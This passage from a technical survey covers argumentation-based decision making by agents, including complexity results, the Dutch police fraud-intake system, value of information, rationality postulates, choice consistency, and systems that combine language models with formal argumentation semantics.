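| some stable extension | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| every stable extension | coNP | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ |
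| some preferred extension | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| every preferred extension | Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ |

The first row shows how the open questions add difficulty. Computing one grounded extension is easy. A single completion in which the argument has another status is enough to refute stability, and a pair of completions that differ in one item is enough to prove relevance. Both are easy to check but may be hard to find. Mailly and Rossit had already shown that stability under grounded semantics is at least as hard as any problem in P and no harder than coNP. The later result shows that it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

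These completeness results mean that no polynomial-time method exists for the problems outside P unless P = NP, which remains an open question.

In practice, an agent is usually uncertain about facts, and one fact can create or remove several arguments at once. In *Arguing with incomplete information*, Odekerken (2024) studies an agent that builds its arguments from rules, where the facts it may learn must be consistent with one another. Under grounded semantics, this consistency requirement raises the complexity of relevance from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while stability remains coNP-complete.

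Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, study a narrower question that can be much easier to answer: which open items could affect whether a given set of arguments is an extension. In the truck graph, {down, South} is admissible exactly when the driver does not report the bridge open, so the driver's call is relevant to this set but the bulletin is not. Xiong and Zhang find the relevant items in polynomial time for admissible, complete and stable extensions. The problem is harder for preferred extensions, and they leave its exact complexity open for the grounded extension. Their methods suit an agent that has already built a full case for one option and wants to know what could undermine it. An agent that only asks whether "North" is acceptable, whatever arguments support it, still faces the problems in the table.

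They also define an item as strongly relevant if the agent must settle it on every route to stability. If either of two drivers could refute the satellite report, a call to each is relevant to accepting "North", but neither call is strongly relevant because the other call would be enough. If only one driver could refute the report, the agent cannot accept "North" without calling that driver.

### A police system that knows when to stop asking

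The Dutch police use stability to decide when to stop questioning people who report online trade fraud. They receive about 40,000 such complaints a year, according to Odekerken, Borg and Bex, in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*. Many complaints leave out facts that matter legally, so analysts often had to contact the complainant again. Odekerken's thesis describes the intake system that now asks for these facts at the start:

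1. The citizen describes the case in free text. The program extracts facts by matching patterns in the text, and the citizen can correct them.
2. The program applies 43 rules to these facts and builds arguments about seven possible follow-up actions, such as accepting the complaint or consulting a human expert.
3. It checks whether the status of each action is stable.
4. If any status is not stable, it asks the relevant question with the highest priority and returns to step 2. Otherwise it gives its advice with an explanation.

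In a simplified version of the rules, a case is fraud if the complainant paid, received nothing and fell for a trick, such as a fake tracking code or a fake payment. Once the complainant mentions a fake tracking code, asking about a fake payment becomes irrelevant, because one trick is enough.

There are 15 facts the program can ask about, and each may turn out true or false or stay unknown. This gives 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, possible outcomes, which the designers cut to 5.4 million by ruling out contradictory answers. The program uses a polynomial-time method instead of going through them all. This method never classifies an unstable status as stable, though it may miss a stable one. When it does, the citizen answers an unnecessary question but does not get premature advice. On 160,000 generated cases, a check took 1.7 milliseconds on average.

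Citizens have used the system more than 300,000 times since September 2019, and users rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average in a pop-up poll. Its advice agrees with the human analyst's decision in about 85% of submitted complaints. This agreement is more informative because analysts typically decide without relying on the advice. Some disagreements arise because analysts decide later, when they know more, for example that a web shop has since proved fraudulent. The 85% covers only people who filed a complaint, so it would miss any case in which the system's advice wrongly led someone not to file. These results also do not measure how many questions the stopping rule saves.

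*Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, a Dutch government Algorithm Register entry last changed in November 2025, lists the system as still in use. According to the entry, filing a report may take a little longer than before, but the police have fewer questions afterwards. Citizens may ignore the advice, and the police process every report regardless.

A second police tool classifies web shops as honest or fraudulent and identifies which missing facts would change the classification. In one example, it classifies a shop as honest but reports that this would change if payments went to a foreign bank account. The analyst can check this by making a payment. The tool's output shows that the test payment is relevant, but not that it is worth the money and the analyst's time.

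### What an answer is worth

Odekerken acknowledges that an agent may face too many relevant questions and need to order them, and suggests basing the order on past conversations or probabilities. Kakas and Moraïtis's abduction of missing facts has the same gap, since it finds facts to check but does not estimate how much each is worth checking. Decision theory provides this estimate through the value of information, which is how much learning a fact is expected to improve the agent's choice.

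Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.6. Without further information, North has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the agent goes South for 0.5. If it could check the bridge first, it would go North when the bridge is open and South when it is down, which is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62 on average. The check therefore adds 0.12, and the agent should pay for it only if it costs less than that. In general, the value of perfect information about the state s is

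Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s).

The value depends heavily on how likely the bridge is to be open:

| Probability that the bridge is open | Choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | South | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | South | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | South | 0.12 |
| 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | either | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | North | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | North | 0.005 |

The state of the bridge is relevant in every row because it could change which option is better. But when the agent is almost sure of the state, even a small check uses more resources than its result justifies. Checking is most valuable at a probability of 5/7, where the two options are equally good.

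Real checks are rarely perfect. If the probability that the bridge is open is 0.6, an independent report that is right 80% of the time raises the expected utility by 0.056, to 0.556. A report that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a report that the bridge was open would raise the probability only to 0.69, still below 5/7, and the agent would go South anyway.

Two such reports together are worth about 0.011, because if both indicate that the bridge is open, the probability rises to 0.77 and the agent goes North. An agent that considers one question at a time would reject each report and miss this gain. Comparing every combination of questions avoids the mistake but takes longer.

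### Robinson's value of information for argument graphs

Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, values a finding by how much it would change the conclusions of an argument graph. Let O be the set of arguments the analyst is interested in, U(e, F) a score for argument e in graph F, and d a measure of difference. The value of adding new arguments and attacks B is

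V(B) = Σ d(U(e, F ∪ B), U(e, F)), summed over every e in O.

A matching formula values evidence already in the graph by measuring the effect of removing it. In a probabilistic graph, the score can be the probability that e is accepted under the semantics, and d can be the size of the change in that probability. Robinson also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. He avoids rewarding evidence simply for making the leading hypothesis more certain, because doing so would encourage confirmation bias.

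Robinson's example is the tanker Aegean II, which armed men boarded off Somalia in August 2020. The two hypotheses are that the men were pirates and that they were local police. Police uniforms and local media reports count against piracy, while the history of piracy in the area counts weakly against the police. Using probabilities he chose for illustration, Robinson gets 0.06 for piracy and 0.44 for the police. He concludes that evidence against the police hypothesis is more valuable, because a new argument with probability 0.5 is worth 0.113 if it attacks that hypothesis but only 0.029 if it attacks the media reports.

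The example also shows that some evidence matters only in combination with other evidence. In the version without probabilities, the uniforms and the media reports each defeat the piracy hypothesis, so piracy becomes acceptable only if both are removed.

Robinson's measure can rank findings differently from expected utility. Suppose "North" is acceptable with probability 0.6. Proof that the bridge is down would lower this to 0, a change of 0.6, while proof that it is open would raise it to 1, a change of 0.4. Robinson's measure ranks the first finding higher because the change is larger. But the agent already planned to go South, so it would gain nothing from learning that the bridge is down, and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 from learning that the bridge is open.

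There are two reasons for the difference. Robinson's scores measure changes in belief, so they would be the same even if South were worth 0.8, in which case neither finding could affect the choice. He also values a specified finding, whereas an agent that runs a check does not know beforehand what it will find. But his general formula allows other scores. If U is the expected utility of the agent's best option, the two findings are worth 0 and 0.2, and weighting them by their probabilities gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, as before.

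Measuring the change in belief makes more sense for an analyst who reports on hypotheses without knowing what decisions will depend on them. Robinson leaves the cost and risk of collecting evidence to be weighed separately, which is difficult when the value of the evidence is a divergence between probabilities and collecting it takes money or endangers a crew. An agent that uses expected utility can subtract the cost and risk from the value once it has put them all on one scale.

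### Computing time as a cost

An agent can also use more computing time to reach a better decision. How much it needs depends on the choice of semantics, as the first column of the complexity table shows. The grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time, while deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred or stable extension is NP-complete. Deciding whether it belongs to every preferred extension is harder still (Π₂ᵖ-complete).

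These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, by Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, describes the 2025 contest, which used 322 graphs with at least 100 arguments each. In the main track, exact solvers had 1,200 seconds per problem. A solver's score was its average time in seconds, counting 2,400 for each problem it failed to finish. A score of 88 therefore means the solver left at most 88/2,400, or 3.7%, of the problems unsolved. A separate track gave inexact solvers 60 seconds and counted their correct answers.

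| The argument is in | Best exact score | Solved by that solver, at least | Most correct answers in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| some preferred extension | 88 | 96.3% | 304 |
| every preferred extension | 127 | 94.7% | 306 |
| some stable extension | 73 | 96.9% | 310 |
| every stable extension | 103 | 95.7% | 307 |

Even problems that are hard in theory can thus often be solved on graphs with hundreds of arguments. Relevance is harder to compute. Odekerken's exact algorithms are fast enough for hundreds of arguments under grounded semantics, but only for tens under complete semantics, which considers every admissible set that contains all the arguments it defends. The relief agent's graph is far smaller, so computing time would matter only if the agent had to weigh hundreds of reports.

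A long run can still lose more value through delay than its result adds. Suppose each minute of delay reduces the value of either delivery by 0.01. A solver that used its full 20 minutes would lose the agent 0.2, which is more than the 0.12 it would gain from knowing for certain whether the bridge was open.

Inexact solvers are faster, but their reliability varies with the question. The inexact solver ARIPOTER answered 304 problems correctly for "every preferred extension" but only 167 for "every stable extension". An agent can protect itself by asking for a witness, a set of arguments that proves the answer. For example, an admissible set that contains "North" proves that "North" belongs to some preferred extension, and is quick to check. A "no" answer generally has no such short proof, so an agent has less reason to trust it from an inexact solver. Checking witnesses can also help with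 exact solvers, since ICCMA's *Results and Data*, the competition's results page, notes erroneous outputs from one of them.

In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022), Odekerken distinguishes three approaches to hard problems. Exact solvers are often fast but may take exponential time. Learned approximations are fast and quite accurate, but nobody can prove how accurate they are. She prefers the third approach, approximations that can be analysed mathematically, like the stability check in the police system, because the designer then knows which kind of error to expect.

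Some methods give usable results even if the agent interrupts them. The grounded extension grows in rounds, and once an argument is accepted, it stays accepted. An agent that runs out of time can therefore rely on every argument it has accepted so far and reject whatever those arguments attack. It should not treat the remaining arguments as undecided, because a later round might have accepted or rejected them.

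Random sampling is also interruptible. Robinson notes that for large probabilistic graphs, analysts estimate probabilities by sampling possible graphs instead of listing them all. If the true probability that "North" is acceptable is 0.6, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.05, and one from 10,000 samples about 0.005. The relief agent only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 5/7. Since 0.6 is more than two standard errors below that threshold with 100 samples, 100 will usually be enough, and taking 9,900 more would delay the truck unnecessarily.

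## What is and is not guaranteed about the choice

Extra computing time only brings the relief agent closer to the answer its method defines. With that answer, the agent may have no option to choose, or may send the truck to the wrong town. Researchers have proved that some methods avoid some of these failures, but each proof depends on conditions that a real agent may not meet.

### When the agent accepts exactly one option

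Every argumentation framework has exactly one grounded extension, but that extension may contain no option or several. Suppose that each option has one practical argument and that these arguments all attack one another. The agent drops an attack if its target is worth more than the attacker, while attacks from factual arguments on practical ones always succeed. In a finite graph, the agent then accepts exactly one option if three conditions hold:

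- The agent accepts or rejects every factual argument and leaves none undecided.
- At least one option survives the facts, which means that no accepted factual argument attacks it.
- No two options have the same value.

The proof follows the growth of the grounded extension:

1. Let E be the set of accepted factual arguments. Practical arguments never attack factual ones, so E does not depend on which options are in the graph, as Amgoud proved.
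2. Let x be the most valuable option that survives the facts. If a factual argument attacks x, the agent has not accepted it and must have rejected it, so E attacks it.
3. Any option that attacks x is worth more than x. It cannot have survived the facts, because x is the best option that did, so E attacks it too.
4. E therefore defends x against every attacker, and the agent accepts x.
5. The agent rejects all the other options, because E attacks those worth more than x and x attacks those worth less.

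If the driver is the more reliable source, E is {open} and the agent accepts North. If the satellite service is more reliable, E is {down} and the agent accepts South.

Now suppose that the two sources are equally reliable. "Down" and "open" attack each other, "down" attacks "North", and "North" attacks "South". Every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the agent accepts nothing. The truck could undoubtedly reach South, but the agent cannot accept going there while a more valuable option may be available.

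A fallback option does not help. If the designer adds "stay at the depot" with a value of 0.1, no fact attacks it, but "North" attacks it. Since "North" is undecided, the fallback is undecided too.

The agent can accept an option without settling every fact, once it has rejected every option worth more and every factual objection to the option itself. If South were worth 0.8, the agent would accept South without knowing anything about the bridge.

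The two-step method, in which options do not attack each other, still sends the truck South in a tie. But if both roads crossed the disputed bridge, the agent could neither accept nor reject either practical argument, and it would again have no candidate. *Using arguments for making decisions* describes such arguments as "in abeyance". The agent also has no candidate if the facts rule out every option. Amgoud adds that the agent should discard an option if the only accepted arguments about it are against it.

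Options of equal value attack each other, and grounded semantics leaves both undecided unless something else defeats one of them. Vesic's framework ranks all the options but allows ties, so it does not guarantee a single winner either. The lack of a single winner matters little in practice, because an agent that considers two options equally good can pick one at random.

Incomplete rankings cause more trouble because they can still leave every argument with an attacker, which makes the grounded extension empty. In the earlier example with a medical and a food argument for each town, this happens to all four arguments even though the agent prefers North's medical argument.

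### Consistent conclusions and the rationality postulates

An extension never contains two arguments that attack each other, but its conclusions may still be incompatible if the graph is missing an attack. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, show how this happens in systems that build arguments from strict rules, which hold without exception, and defeasible rules, which usually hold.

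| Name | Argument | Last rule used |
|---|---|---|
| ring | John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so he is married | defeasible |
| late | John often stays out late with his friends, so he is a bachelor | defeasible |
| wife | John is married (by "ring"), so he has a wife | strict |
| no wife | John is a bachelor (by "late"), so he does not have a wife | strict |

The arguments "wife" and "no wife" attack each other because their conclusions are contradictory. The system detects no contradiction between "married" and "bachelor", so nothing attacks "ring" or "late". Under grounded semantics, the agent therefore accepts that John is a married bachelor and remains undecided about whether he has a wife.

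Caminada and Amgoud propose three rationality postulates to exclude such results. Every postulate applies to the conclusions of each individual extension and to the conclusions that all extensions share.

- Closure: if the agent accepts the conditions of a strict rule, it also accepts the rule's conclusion.
- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions do not include both a claim and its negation.
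- Indirect consistency: the accepted conclusions remain free of contradiction after the agent adds everything that follows from them by strict rules.

The example satisfies direct consistency, because the system has no rule that makes "bachelor" the negation of "married". It violates closure, because the agent accepts that John is married but not that he has a wife. It also violates indirect consistency, because a user who applied the strict rules to the accepted conclusions would infer that John both has and does not have a wife. Caminada and Amgoud prove that any system that satisfies closure and direct consistency also satisfies indirect consistency.

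This failure can break the guarantee that the agent chooses a single option. Suppose a designer forgets to make the arguments for North and South attack each other, and writes only two strict rules, that a truck sent North is in North tonight and that a truck sent South is not. The agent could then accept both dispatch orders and remain undecided only about where the truck will be tonight.

One of the repair's two parts is transposition, which adds the missing reverse forms of each strict rule. From φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, the system derives a rule for each i that concludes ¬φᵢ from ¬ψ and the other conditions. In John's case, this adds "if he has no wife, he is not married" and "if he has a wife, he is not a bachelor". The agent can now extend "wife" into an argument that John is not a bachelor, and "no wife" into an argument that he is not married. The arguments "ring" and "late" both have attackers,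 so under grounded semantics the agent accepts only the evidence about the ring and the late nights.

Even with transposition, the arguments "late" and "ring" can still appear together in an extension under preferred semantics. "Late" concludes that John is a bachelor, so it attacks the new argument that he is not, and "ring" attacks its own new attacker in the same way.

Restricted rebutting, the other part of the repair, prevents this by letting an argument contradict another only at a conclusion that comes from a defeasible rule. The new argument that John is not a bachelor ends with a strict rule, so "late" can no longer attack it directly. The agent then has two preferred extensions, one in which John is married and has a wife, and one in which he is a bachelor and has no wife.

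Caminada and Amgoud prove that transposition and restricted rebutting together guarantee all three postulates under grounded, complete and preferred semantics, provided the strict rules do not contradict each other. Transposition adds few rules, since a rule with k conditions has at most k transpositions. The method also handles conflicts that arise only among three or more claims, as with the three villages, where the tank holds enough fuel for any two trips but not all three. Caminada and Amgoud found that some earlier systems handled John's case correctly but failed on these larger conflicts.

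Using preferences requires further conditions, because preferences can cancel the attacks that transposition adds. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) gives two conditions that are together sufficient in ASPIC+, a widely used system of this kind: the rules and premises are well defined, and the preference relation is "reasonable". *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) proves closure and both forms of consistency for complete extensions, as long as no extension contains two arguments that attack each other, even if the attack is not a defeat.

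The earlier river example shows an unreasonable preference relation. When the agent multiplied trust values, each of the three incompatible reports outranked the case against it, so the agent could not reject any of them. If the agent takes the minimum trust value instead, the weakest report in a contradictory set can never outrank the case against it.

Restricted rebutting also has the drawback of preventing some direct replies. Someone who hears that John has a wife cannot reply that he has none, but must dispute the inference from the ring to the marriage. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) reviews attempts to allow such direct replies. An earlier system that allowed them satisfied the three postulates only under grounded semantics, with transposition and a complete preference ordering.

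They also consider two later postulates, non-interference and crash-resistance, which require that unrelated bodies of information do not affect each other. A repair that Caminada and Amgoud also considered shows why these postulates are needed. It adds every rule that follows from the strict rules in classical logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. The agent could then combine two conflicting weather reports into an argument that the bridge is not open, which could leave "open" undecided and stop the truck.

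Cramer and Friese's framework satisfies all five postulates under a version of preferred semantics, and lets arguments attack both conclusions and the use of defeasible rules. It records which arguments jointly support a strict conclusion. If the agent must reject that conclusion but accepts all its supporters except one, the agent also rejects the remaining supporter, unless that supporter is stronger than one of the others. The proof for an earlier version of this approach overlooked strict rules without conditions, which could violate closure.

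### Choices from different menus

The postulates apply to one set of arguments at a time, so an agent can satisfy them and still choose erratically when its options change. Economists test for this with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Let C(B) be the non-empty set of options that an agent might choose from a menu B. The axiom requires that, for any two menus B and B′ that both contain x and y,

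if x ∈ C(B) and y ∈ C(B′), then x ∈ C(B′).

If the agent was willing to choose x when y was available, it cannot later choose y over x. For example, an agent that chooses only North from {North, South} cannot choose only South from {North, South, East}. It may choose North, East or both.

*An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues, 2017) presents a framework that satisfies this axiom. In the paper's example, a robot must decide which of three boxes to carry to a store. It prefers boxes near itself, boxes near the store and small boxes, in that order of importance.

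| Comparison | Nearer the robot | Nearer the store | Smaller | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 and box 2 | box 1 | box 2 | neither | box 1 |
| Box 1 and box 3 | box 1 | box 1 | box 1 | box 1 |
| Box 2 and box 3 | box 2 | box 2 | box 2 | box 2 |

Each fact activates two arguments. For example, "box 1 is nearer the robot than box 2" activates an argument that box 1 is better than box 2 and another that box 2 is not better than box 1. The framework contains 42 possible arguments for three boxes, and the facts in the table activate 16 of them. These arguments conflict only over boxes 1 and 2. Arguments about distance from the robot defeat arguments about distance from the store, so the robot concludes that box 1 is better.

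Two decision rules then turn these conclusions into a choice. The robot selects a box if it is better than some other box and no box is better than it. It selects two boxes together if neither is better than the other and no third box is better than either. Here it selects box 1. If distance from the store mattered most, it would select box 2. In another scenario, two boxes have the same attributes and both are better than a third, so the robot selects both.

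Ferretti and colleagues prove that, if the criteria have a strict order of importance, the framework produces a complete and transitive preference relation. It can compare any two options, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. They then prove two theorems under the same condition:

- From any menu, the framework selects exactly the options that are at least as good as every other option on the menu.
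- The framework's choices satisfy the weak axiom.

The framework also requires that no single criterion ranks options in a circle, and the proofs assume that the evidence contains every comparison the criteria need. The last assumption is easy to violate. Suppose the boxes A, B and C are 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 metres from the robot, and its sensor detects which of two boxes is nearer only if the distances differ by more than a metre. C is nearest the store, then B, then A, and all three are the same size. The sensor detects that A is nearer to the robot than C, so A beats C. It can't detect whether A or B is nearer, so the robot compares them by distance from the store, and B beats A. For the same reason, C beats B. Every box loses to another, so the robot selects nothing, although neither criterion is circular.

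The axiom applies only when the menu changes and everything else stays the same. The robot may therefore also change its choice when it gets new evidence, for example if someone moves a box next to it.

A choice can satisfy the axiom without being sensible. For example, a robot that gives top priority to its distance from a box will take a box that is one centimetre nearer, even if it must then carry that box 50 metres further to the store. Ferretti and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also shares several assumptions with classical decision theory. The agent must know all its options and preferences in advance, which excludes preferences that emerge while it deliberates.

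The relief agent also satisfies the axiom if its facts are settled, its options have fixed and distinct values, and every menu has at least one option that the facts don't rule out. It then always picks the most valuable of the remaining options. However, a new option often brings new arguments, which may also affect the old options.

### New arguments that the agent does not accept

A study of grocery sales shows that adding an option few people want can change which of the other options they choose. A shop sold two brands of baked beans in cans of the same size, and the cheaper brand had 19% of sales. The shop then added a smaller can of the cheaper brand at the same price as the original can. Hardly anyone bought the smaller can, but the original can's share rose to 33%.

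Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, cite this study and ask whether argumentation has the same weakness. They consider adding new arguments without changing the attacks between the old ones. If the agent accepts none of the new arguments, reference independence requires it to accept exactly the arguments it accepted before.

Their main example starts with two arguments, where a attacks b. Nothing attacks a, so the agent accepts it:

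F(∅) = {a}, and F({a}) = {a}.

An adviser then adds a third argument, c, which attacks a and is attacked by b. The attacks now form a cycle in which every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the agent accepts nothing. Adding c made the agent give up a, although the agent does not accept c and a still attacks b. Kampik and Nieves interpret the first result as a preference for accepting a over accepting nothing, and the second as the reverse.

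They show that grounded, complete, preferred and stable semantics all fail this test, as do five less common semantics. Two semantics pass a weaker version, in which the agent may choose among extensions and only needs to find one that is the same as before or contains a new argument:

- Naive semantics uses the largest sets of arguments that do not attack each other.
- CF2 semantics divides the graph into groups of arguments that can reach each other through attacks. It works through the groups in the direction of the attacks and chooses a largest conflict-free set in each.

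On the three-argument cycle, both semantics give the extensions {a}, {b} and {c}, so the agent may keep a. But if the agent accepts only the arguments that are in every CF2 extension, it accepts none, so CF2 fails too.

Both semantics pass the test, but neither requires an extension to defend its members, so an agent that keeps a has no answer to c. Naive semantics also ignores the direction of attacks. If the relief agent had only the arguments "down" and "North", {North} would be a naive extension, and the agent could send the truck to a bridge that its only source reports as impassable. CF2 avoids this mistake because it evaluates "down" before "North".

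Reference dependence gives a dishonest adviser a way to influence the agent. Suppose the relief agent has accepted the driver's report and is about to go North. Three anonymous messages then arrive. The first warns of an ambush on the road to North and says the second message is false. The second says the third is false, and the third says the first is false. The messages attack one another in a cycle, and the first also attacks "North", so grounded semantics leaves all three messages and "North" undecided. The agent now sends the truck South under the two-step method, but accepts neither option under the one-step method.

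Even messages with a reliability of only 0.1 could have this effect. They are equally unreliable, so each defeats the next, and a factual objection to an option succeeds regardless of how the two rank. A designer could reduce the problem by setting a minimum reliability for factual objections, but the agent would then also ignore a correct warning from an unknown source.

Kampik and Nieves describe a similar deception, in which an adviser claims to be adding new options but also changes the agent's assessment of the old ones. They suggest that the agent first check whether the proposal adds a cycle. If it does, the agent can compare its decisions before and after the change and keep the original if the two are inconsistent.

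A defeasible conclusion ought to change when someone raises a new objection that the agent leaves undecided. For example, a warning of an ambush may be worth investigating even if the agent does not yet believe it. The test does not distinguish undecided objections from rejected ones. Under grounded semantics, if the agent rejects every new argument, it accepts the same old arguments as before, because the old arguments it accepts already counter every new objection. In the three-argument cycle, c has an effect because it is undecided. Kampik and Nieves leave a version of the test that recognises undecided arguments for later work, and do not claim that every application should enforce reference independence.

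The reply is weaker when the undecided objection carries no information. Each of the three messages contains only the claim that another is false, and if the agent lets them divert the truck, anyone with three accounts can block its decisions. Grounded semantics cannot distinguish these messages from an honest dispute between witnesses, because the graphs may be identical, so the agent has to investigate the sources.

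Kampik and Nieves also prove that most of the semantics they study, including grounded and preferred, pass the weaker test if the agent restricts which arguments can be added. A new argument may not create a cycle of attacks, and no chain of attacks may lead to it from an existing cycle. Every new argument is then either accepted or rejected. They concede that avoiding cycles is often impractical. The restriction would exclude the driver's first report, because "open" and "down" attack each other. It is better for the agent to examine an argument that violates the restriction than to ban it.

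They argue that this restriction does not protect agents that use preferences. However, their counterexample uses a test that ignores defence and accepts an argument only if it ranks at least as high as each of its attackers. In it, c attacks d and d attacks a. The preferences as printed would make d acceptable, so the example works only if d does not rank as high as c. The agent then rejects a because of d, even though c attacks d. If the agent used preferences only to drop failed attacks, and then computed a grounded extension, c would defend a and the agent would keep it.

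### Why the choice may not maximise expected utility

Even without any interference, the agent's choice may have a lower expected utility than the alternative. Suppose that the driver has a reliability of 0.51 and the satellite service 0.49. "Open" defeats "down", and the agent accepts it outright and goes North. If 0.51 is the probability that the bridge is open, the expected utilities are

EU(North) = 0.51 × 0.7 = 0.357 and EU(South) = 0.5.

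The agent loses 0.143 in expected utility because it treated a claim as settled when the claim was barely more likely than not to be true. The result changes little if the two reliabilities are treated as the accuracy of independent sources. The probability that the bridge is open is then 0.52, and North's expected utility is 0.364.

Suppose more generally that the two reliabilities are p and 1 − p, where p is the probability that the bridge is open. Let North be worth u if the truck arrives and South be worth v, with v less than u. An agent that decides by accepted arguments goes North when p exceeds 1/2. An agent that maximises expected utility goes North when p exceeds v/u. The two rules agree for every p only if v is half of u.

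| Worth of North and South | Probability that the bridge is open | Choice by accepted arguments | EU(North) | EU(South) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.51 | North | 0.357 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.75 | North | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.49 | South | 0.343 | 0.1 |

The agent can therefore take too much risk, as in the first row, or be too cautious, as in the last. Requiring stronger evidence before accepting "open" would fix the first case but not the last. The right threshold is 5/7 when South is worth 0.5 and 1/7 when it is worth 0.1, so the agent cannot set it without considering what the options are worth.

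The agent maximises expected utility if the facts it accepts are certain and it picks the single most valuable option they allow. This is not guaranteed when a budget covers several goals, because pairwise defeats can reduce the total value.

An agent can satisfy the weak axiom and still have this problem. If it accepts "open" at 0.51, it will choose North whenever the only alternatives are South or less valuable options, so its choices are consistent. Ferretti and colleagues' theorems link their framework to a ranking of options, but a ranking does not determine how much risk the agent should accept for a better outcome.

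The value of 0.357 for North assumes that 0.51 is a probability. If reliabilities only rank sources, as a defender of argumentation may object, 0.357 has no meaning and the agent has not violated expected utility theory. But the agent then also cannot tell whether the bridge is almost certainly open or nearly as likely to be down, which it needs to know before risking the truck. If 0.51 is a probability, the agent can value North at 0.51 × 0.7 = 0.357 and stop treating the disputed report as an objection to the trip. It would then choose South, which has a value of 0.5. The arguments would still show where the estimate came from, but the agent would choose by expected utility.

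### Arguments that nobody supplied

These guarantees all depend on the arguments the agent has. Suppose it knows for certain that the bridge is open, but an unreported landslide blocks the road beyond. The agent accepts exactly one option, North, and its conclusions are consistent. It has ignored no objection, and it would choose North over South from any larger set of options. North also has the higher expected utility given what the agent knows, but the truck does not arrive because the landslide blocks its way.

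Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, distinguish all the arguments that someone could use in thinking about a decision (S*) from those that an analyst has gathered (S). In all but the most trivial cases, S is only part of S*. In one of their examples, one alternative is better than another on every listed criterion, which seems a conclusive reason to rank it higher. Someone then points out that the list omits fairness, on which the first alternative is worse.

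They define an argument as decisive if no argument in S* ever makes it ineffective in the decision maker's eyes. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows all of S*. So they look for conditions under which an analyst can draw conclusions about S* from the arguments already gathered, and test those conclusions by presenting the decision maker with counter-arguments. The relief agent could do something similar by asking people who know the road to North what else might stop a truck.

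## Agents whose arguments come from language models

The relief agent can weigh only the arguments it is given. It can get more by asking people who know the road or by querying a language model. A model can process hundreds of reports and list reasons for and against each trip within seconds, but it can also include a landslide that never happened or miss a real one. Several recent systems therefore use a model to generate the arguments and a formal semantics to determine which ones prevail.

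### Four stages from text to decision

Han and colleagues divide the work of such systems into four stages. The system builds arguments and the relations between them, assigns them strengths or priorities, applies a semantics, and turns the result into a decision.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, present one of the simplest, ArgLLM, which checks whether a claim is true:

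1. It asks a language model for one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. A deeper version then does the same for each of those two arguments.
2. It asks the model how confident it is in each argument and uses the answers as base strengths.
3. It computes the claim's final strength with DF-QuAD, the multiplying formula described earlier.
4. It labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

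The example claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scores the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final strength is 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. A final strength of 0.75 implies a starting score of about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised the model's initial score by only about 0.04.

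Later systems change one or more of the stages. ArgRAG (2025) uses retrieved passages as arguments and, according to *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026), needs no training. LLM-ASPIC+ (2025) and ArgCheck (2026) compute a grounded extension and pass it to a language model, which gives the final answer. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several instances of a model argue as experts. ArgEval, from *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026), recommends treatments based on clinical guidelines.

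| System | Build | Assess | Semantics | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | Model writes arguments for and against a claim | Model scores each argument | DF-QuAD | True if the score exceeds 0.5 |
| ArgRAG | Model labels how retrieved passages relate to the claim and to each other | Every argument starts at 0.5 | Quadratic energy | By the claim's score |
| LLM-ASPIC+ | Model extracts rules from text | Model extracts preferences between rules | Grounded | Model answers, guided by the extension |
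| ArgCheck | System collects evidence | Some sources take priority over others | Grounded | Model answers, guided by the extension |
| ARGORA | Model experts propose answers and debate them | Coordinating model scores each argument | Numerical | Highest-scoring answer, unless a model acting as judge overrides it |
| ArgEval | Model builds one reusable graph per option | Model scores each argument and states when it applies | DF-QuAD | By the options' scores |

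Most of these systems build a new graph for every question, but ArgEval's model reads the guidelines once and attaches a condition to each argument. In the graph for one treatment of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, an objection applies only if the tumour involves a brain area that controls a function such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general fitness. For each patient, the program removes the arguments whose conditions fail and scores the rest. Dejl and colleagues found that ArgEval performed competitively with a reasoning model while using a fraction of the computation per case.

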